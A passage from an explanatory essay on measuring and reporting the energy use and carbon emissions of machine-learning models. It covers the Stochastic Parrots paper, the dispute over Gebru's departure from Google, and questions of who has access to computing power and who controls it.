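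### How accurate the estimates are

In April 2021 Patterson and colleagues used Google's power measurements to test the two web calculators. They entered the details of their own models and of GPT-3, then compared the results with their figures for emissions. The ML Emissions Calculator's estimates were between 0.53 and 1.64 times the measured values, averaging 0.92. Those from Green Algorithms were between 0.91 and 2.42 times the measured values, averaging 1.48. The test was not fully independent, because the ML Emissions Calculator had by then adopted Google's power figures for two of the chips.

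An error of this size is tolerable for most purposes and far smaller than the 88-fold error in the estimate for the architecture search. But the calculators would not have prevented the larger error, because the user has to supply the number of chip-hours. The results also depend on the settings. Lannelongue and colleagues used world averages for overhead and carbon intensity, and estimated the emissions from training Google's chatbot Meena at 164 tonnes. When Patterson and colleagues selected Google's cloud in Virginia, the same calculator gave 85 tonnes, compared with their own figure of 96.

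Software that reads sensors avoids some of these problems, but estimates still differ between programs. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compares several of them on two small jobs, a digit classifier and a program that removes noise from images. In some of the tests, the energy attributed to memory differed more than a hundredfold depending on the tool or its settings. To compare two papers' carbon figures, a reader needs to know which tool each team used and how they set it up.

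Some researchers therefore report energy and leave out carbon. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a comparison of AI agents for software developers, measured every run with CodeCarbon but omitted the tool's emissions figures. All the runs used the same electricity grid, so carbon was energy multiplied by a constant.

### Conference rules and the EU AI Act

NLP conferences began by inviting work on efficiency. SustaiNLP, a workshop on simple and efficient language processing, first met in November 2020. Patterson and colleagues praised it, along with the "Efficient and Green" tracks at the 2021 meetings of EACL and NAACL, the European and North American counterparts of ACL. The workshop and tracks gave researchers somewhere to publish work on efficiency, but required nothing of anyone else.

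In a NeurIPS 2020 competition to translate plain English into command-line commands, the organisers measured the energy use of each entry with experiment-impact-tracker. In *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), they explained that they were following the recommendations of *Green AI* and related work, and they also cited the 2019 paper, documenting how the papers led to a change in practice.

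The rules for ordinary papers mostly concern computing. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked authors what hardware they had used and how much computing their experiments took. It encouraged them to use a carbon tracker but did not require it. ACL conferences soon adopted a checklist covering the number of parameters, the total computing budget (in GPU hours, for example) and the type of machines. Both checklists are close to what Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had requested in 2019, although such checklists are mainly meant to let others reproduce the results. Energy use and carbon emissions also cannot be calculated from GPU hours alone.

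Patterson and colleagues recommended that papers on computationally intensive models explicitly state their energy use and emissions, partly so that researchers would compete on more than quality.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers who do not know the figure may base it on the computing they used. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce it. Developers must give the documentation to regulators on request but need not publish it, so the figures may not reach researchers or users. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

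### Whether reporting improved

Henderson and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2019. Only one measured energy use and none reported carbon emissions, although 45 gave a running time and 46 named the hardware.

The best evidence on how disclosure changed comes from Luccioni and colleagues, who examined 754 well-known models released between 2010 and early 2025, from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Before 2019, none of the developers had disclosed energy use or emissions, though 17% of the models came with enough information for outsiders to estimate them. Direct disclosure rose to a peak of 10% in 2022, then fell. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models on the list came with no usable information.

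Luccioni and colleagues linked the rise to growing awareness and mentioned the 2019 paper as part of that period. The timing fits, but open model releases were also becoming more common in those years, and the audit cannot separate the two causes. Luccioni and colleagues blamed the fall on the commercial turn after ChatGPT, when developers stopped publishing even the size of their models. The fall is also evidence against inconvenience being the main obstacle, since tracking tools were freely available throughout and a company that trains a leading model can measure its own electricity use.

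Disclosure is even less common when models are weighted by use. Luccioni and colleagues looked at the 20 most popular models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many language models. Only one, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, came with direct figures. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the text, while those with direct disclosure handled 2%.

None of this shows whether ordinary research papers have improved since 2019. Rojahn and Grum (2025), in *Green AI*, a review with the same title as the 2019 paper, found that research on AI's energy use had grown, from six suitable studies in 2019 to 24 in 2024. But we can infer little from this growth about how often other researchers report energy use. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023), in *Counting Carbon*, gathered emissions data for 95 models and proposed a central repository for such data.

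Attention has moved from training to inference. Luccioni, Strubell and Yacine Jernite developed a method for measuring the energy of individual queries, which became the basis of the AI Energy Score, a project to compare models on the same tasks. A thousand queries took 0.06 watt-hours of GPU energy with a tiny version of BERT and 3,426 with Command-R Plus, a large text generator. Strubell's involvement connects this work to the 2019 paper more directly than most citations do.

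In August 2025, Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and data-centre overhead. Until then, the most common figure in the press had been 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query, which Luccioni and colleagues traced to an offhand remark by Alphabet's chairman and a Google blog post from 2009. Of the 100 articles they checked, 53 repeated it or the related claim that a query uses ten times as much energy as a web search. Google's figure is about a twelfth of the 3 watt-hour estimate and is based on measurements, though of a different product. It leaves out training, and a median gives little information about the longest and most energy-intensive requests. Google also did not disclose how many prompts Gemini handles, so outsiders cannot use the figure to work out the total energy they use.

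## The Stochastic Parrots paper, the dispute at Google and access to computing

Carbon trackers and conference checklists help researchers count the energy and computing that a model uses. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked who benefits from that energy use and who is harmed by it. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without understanding them. Most of the paper is about biased training data and people who mistake fluent text for meaning. Its third section, little more than a page long, covers environmental impact and financial cost and relies heavily on the 2019 paper by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum.

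### The borrowed figures

Bender and colleagues compared the 284 tons estimated for Google's architecture search with the 5 tons that an average person emits in a year, which would make the search equal to about 57 years of one person's emissions. They wrote that Strubell and colleagues had "trained" a big Transformer with architecture search, but the team had only calculated the emissions from Google's published figures. Google later reported 3.2 tons for the search, which is less than eight months of one person's emissions.

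The search is also an odd example for a paper about the size of language models. Its candidates were translation models with about 64 million parameters each, according to Patterson and colleagues, while Google's Switch-C, the largest model that Bender and colleagues listed, has 1.57 trillion. The search needed so much computing because it trained so many models, and their size had little to do with it.

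Bender and colleagues also wrote that training BERT takes as much energy as a trans-American flight. The 2019 paper had compared emissions rather than energy, and its figure for air travel covered one passenger. Readers who picture the whole plane will overestimate BERT's emissions by a factor of about 275, since Patterson and colleagues estimated that a full jet emits 180 tons on a round trip between San Francisco and New York.

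The last borrowed figure is $150,000, the price of the computing used to gain 0.1 BLEU. BLEU rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in human translations of the same text. The search raised the best score for English to German by 0.1, to 29.7, a gain too small for most readers to notice. Google's correction does not change the price, because Strubell and colleagues based it on their TPU estimate. However, $150,000 was the top of a range that began at about $44,000.

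*Stochastic Parrots* also wrongly states that none of the conference papers sampled in *Green AI* had efficiency as a main contribution. Schwartz and colleagues had found some at every conference. Bender and colleagues described Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's recommendations more accurately.

### From cost to fairness

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum were concerned about researchers who lacked hardware. Bender and colleagues extended that concern to people who may never use a language model. They argued that large models are expensive and cause high carbon emissions, while most language technology serves people who are already well off, such as those who can afford a smart speaker and speak a variety of language that it handles. Climate change, however, affects the world's most marginalised communities first. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, or the 800,000 people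 affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They concluded that environmental impact should be the first consideration for models of this scale.

The claim about carbon still holds after the correction, although its main example does not. The figure of 552 tons for GPT-3, a model Bender and colleagues listed, would have supported the claim better than the architecture search did, but Patterson and colleagues published that figure a month after *Stochastic Parrots* appeared.

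Even 552 tons is only about a sixty-millionth of the world's annual emissions, which Patterson and colleagues put at 33 billion tons, so no single model endangers the Maldives. To support the fairness argument, Bender and colleagues needed a figure for the total emissions of all large models, or for how fast those emissions are growing, but they gave neither.

Google's researchers separately challenged the claim about who benefits, which has little to do with the carbon estimate. Patterson and colleagues pointed out that BERT had improved Google's search results in Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. They also cited GShard, Google's system for translating 100 languages into English, which raised quality by an average of 13.5 BLEU over separate models for each language. The gains were larger for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, than for Spanish. These examples show that a large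 model can serve people outside rich countries, but not that most large models did. Bender and colleagues cited research finding that over 90% of the world's languages, with more than a billion speakers, had little or no support from language technology.

Nobody in this exchange disputed that climate change harms poor communities first. That is a reason for researchers to measure environmental impact and consider who bears it, but it does not show that this impact should take priority over biased training data, which the Stochastic Parrots paper discusses at greater length. Bender and colleagues also allowed that a model that took more energy to train could be the better choice if it used less energy afterwards, so researchers cannot judge a model by its training energy alone.

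### Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru no longer worked at Google when the paper came out. She had co-led its ethical AI team and was known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. Kahn (2020) reported in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* that Google had asked her to withdraw the paper. On 2 December 2020, she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out.

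Google and Timnit Gebru disagree about whether she resigned. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* gives both accounts. Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI research, told staff in an email that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google was unwilling to meet them and accepted her resignation. Gebru wrote that she had asked to negotiate a last date of employment after her holiday, but that Google ended her employment and cut off her email account before she returned.

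Dean also wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He complained that the authors had given Google only a day to review the paper before submitting it to the conference, and that it "ignored too much relevant research", specifically recent work on making language models more energy-efficient and less biased. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, replied that she was open to adding references. The draft already had 128, and MIT Technology Review found that it did mention efforts to shrink models and reduce the computing they need, though it described those efforts as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

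By 9 December, more than 5,300 people had signed a letter of protest, including over 2,200 Google employees. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised to investigate.

The environmental passage played a part, since Dean criticized the paper's treatment of both efficiency and bias. But he gave the two subjects equal weight, and the published accounts do not show that the passage was the deciding reason. The dispute over Gebru's conditions concerned both what Google's researchers wrote and how the company treated them. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Dean objected to missing research but did not dispute the 284 tons, a figure his colleagues could have checked.

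Kahn suggested that Google had a commercial motive, because BERT helped to run its search engine and larger models meant more business for its cloud service. Yet OpenAI had discussed similar problems of bias and environmental harm in its own paper on GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was its only commercial product at the time.

It is unclear whether the dispute prompted Google's correction of April 2021, which Dean co-wrote. The correction came after the dispute, but that order does not establish why Google's researchers began the work. Strubell recalls that early drafts of a later Google paper attacked both the 2019 paper and *Stochastic Parrots*, which gives some support to the idea that the correction was a response. However, the 2021 paper credits Bender and Gebru with raising "several legitimate issues".

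The dispute also put the "five cars" figure back in the news. MIT Technology Review told readers to treat it and the BERT estimate as minimums, because developers train models many times. That is right for BERT, but the "five cars" figure was for a search that already included thousands of training runs.

### Less than a text message per user

Patterson and colleagues addressed whether language models are worth their energy by dividing training emissions among the people a model could serve. Training the largest version of GShard emitted 4.3 tons of CO2 after they subtracted Google's clean-power purchases, and the system could serve 2 billion speakers of languages with little or moderate training data. They put the emissions per person at about 0.005 grams, less than the 0.014 grams they gave for one text message. However, 4.3 tons divided by 2 billion is closer to 0.002 grams.

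The result depends on how many people use the system. GShard's training emissions fall below those of one text message per person only if it has more than about 300 million users, and the figure of 2 billion was for potential users. GShard was also one of the cleanest models that Patterson and colleagues studied. If GPT-3 had 2 billion users, its training emissions would equal those of about 20 text messages per person, which is still very little.

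A stronger objection is that the comparison leaves out inference. If training were a tenth of GShard's lifetime energy, in line with the NVIDIA estimate that Patterson and colleagues cited, the total would be about one and a half text messages per person instead of a fraction of one. Training's share also falls over time, because training happens once while people keep sending queries. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, estimated that at 10 million users a day, ChatGPT would within a few weeks use more energy answering queries than its training had taken.

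Dividing emissions by users also does not answer the question Bender and colleagues asked. Warming depends on total emissions, and almost any product looks harmless when its emissions are divided among enough users. The average also leaves out people who bear some of the damage but never use the product. GShard is again Google's best reply on this point, because it was built for many of the languages that English models do not cover. The same defence would not work for a model that served mainly rich countries.

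### From "rich get richer" to "bigger is better"

Other researchers took up the 2019 paper's concern about access as well as its carbon figures. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had warned that expensive research would deepen a "rich get richer" cycle of funding. A month later, Schwartz and colleagues credited them with showing that rising costs were "raising barriers to participation", and gave further examples. The Allen Institute had spent an estimated $25,000 to train Grover, a text generator, and some estimates for XLNet, a rival to BERT, reached $250,000. Nobody could reproduce the best results of BERT's larger version on a single GPU.

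Schwartz and colleagues hoped that rewarding efficiency would open research to "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop". Their plan would cost far less than the public computing centre Strubell and colleagues had proposed, but it would not help undergraduates study the largest models.

Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker extended the argument from universities to the whole AI industry. Varoquaux develops machine-learning software at the French research institute Inria, Luccioni studied AI's energy use at the company Hugging Face, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. They argued that a preference for scale gives power to the few companies that own the hardware. Even well-funded start-ups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had to lease computing from a handful of suppliers. In 2023, three large cloud companies provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that young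 AI companies raised, and start-ups may pay 80 to 90% of their early funding back to cloud providers. Varoquaux and colleagues argued that companies in that position also decide what AI is for. They cited OpenAI, which softened its ban on military uses in 2024 as its need for revenue grew.

Varoquaux and colleagues found the same preference in peer review. One reviewer of a paper on small-scale data wondered whether its problem "would vanish as the data and model become larger" and asked for a demonstration. They proposed that reviewers should not demand experiments more expensive than those already in a paper. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) adopted that proposal, along with their call to report energy and computing costs.

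The connection with the earlier papers is partly documented. Varoquaux and colleagues cite *Stochastic Parrots*, but for its warning about undocumented training data, and Luccioni has worked with Strubell on measuring energy use. Luccioni's *AI Doesn't Need More Energy* (2025) connected the 2019 paper's two themes more explicitly. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the US Senate that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI. Luccioni responded that AI needed less concentration of power rather than more energy.

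Varoquaux and colleagues also argue that bigger models are often unnecessary, citing tasks such as outlining organs in medical scans and making predictions from tables of data. This is in tension with their worry about exclusion, because if small models were good enough for everything, researchers would lose little by having no access to large ones. The more capable the largest models become, the stronger the case for sharing them rather than doing without them.

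### Renting, reusing and falling prices

Patterson and colleagues pointed out that anyone can rent time in an efficient data centre from Alibaba, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. There are few such companies, but they compete with each other, as the few oil refining companies do. Google also gave researchers some free computing. Still, Patterson and colleagues conceded that many could not afford the training needed for this style of research.

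Renting hardware helps less as models grow. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated in 2019 that renting the GPUs for one BERT training run would cost at most $12,571, which a well-funded university group could afford. Training GPT-3 took 10,000 GPUs of the same type 14.8 days. At the 2019 paper's rental prices, one run would have cost between $2.6 million and $8.8 million.

But most people do not need to train a model from scratch. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, which others can download, run and adapt. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. This comes close to the goal in *Green AI* of enabling an undergraduate with a laptop to do high-quality research. But people who reuse a model cannot choose what went into its training,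 and they depend on a company or laboratory that can afford to train the next one.

Using AI has also become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, who tracked five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill from 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months. Rates differ widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another.

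These are prices for using a finished model at a fixed level of ability. The cost of staying at the frontier has risen. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The total covers much more than one training run, including serving customers, but a competitor would need to pay for most of that too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, whereas the hardware for LISA would have cost $145,000 in 2019.

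A researcher in 2026 can use last year's AI capabilities for very little money, but can afford a smaller share of the cost of building the next model than before. Cheap access settles much of Schwartz and colleagues' complaint about who can take part in research, but not Varoquaux and colleagues' concern about who makes the decisions.

### Public computing

The United States has taken some steps towards the shared academic computing that the 2019 paper proposed. After a campaign led by Stanford University, Congress ordered a plan for a National AI Research Resource in a law that took effect in January 2021. Many academics wanted such a resource, so its resemblance to the 2019 recommendation is not evidence that the paper prompted it. In January 2023, the task force that drew up the plan asked for $2.6 billion over six years, about 25% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure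 in the third quarter of 2026.

In January 2024 the National Science Foundation, the funder that Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had named, opened a pilot programme with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profit organisations. Researchers can apply to it for time on government supercomputers or for donated commercial services. The donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In their 2019 paper, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had hoped that academics would no longer have to rely on these three companies. In late 2025 the programme was still a pilot. Congress had not funded the full plan, and the foundation was looking for an organisation to run a permanent version.
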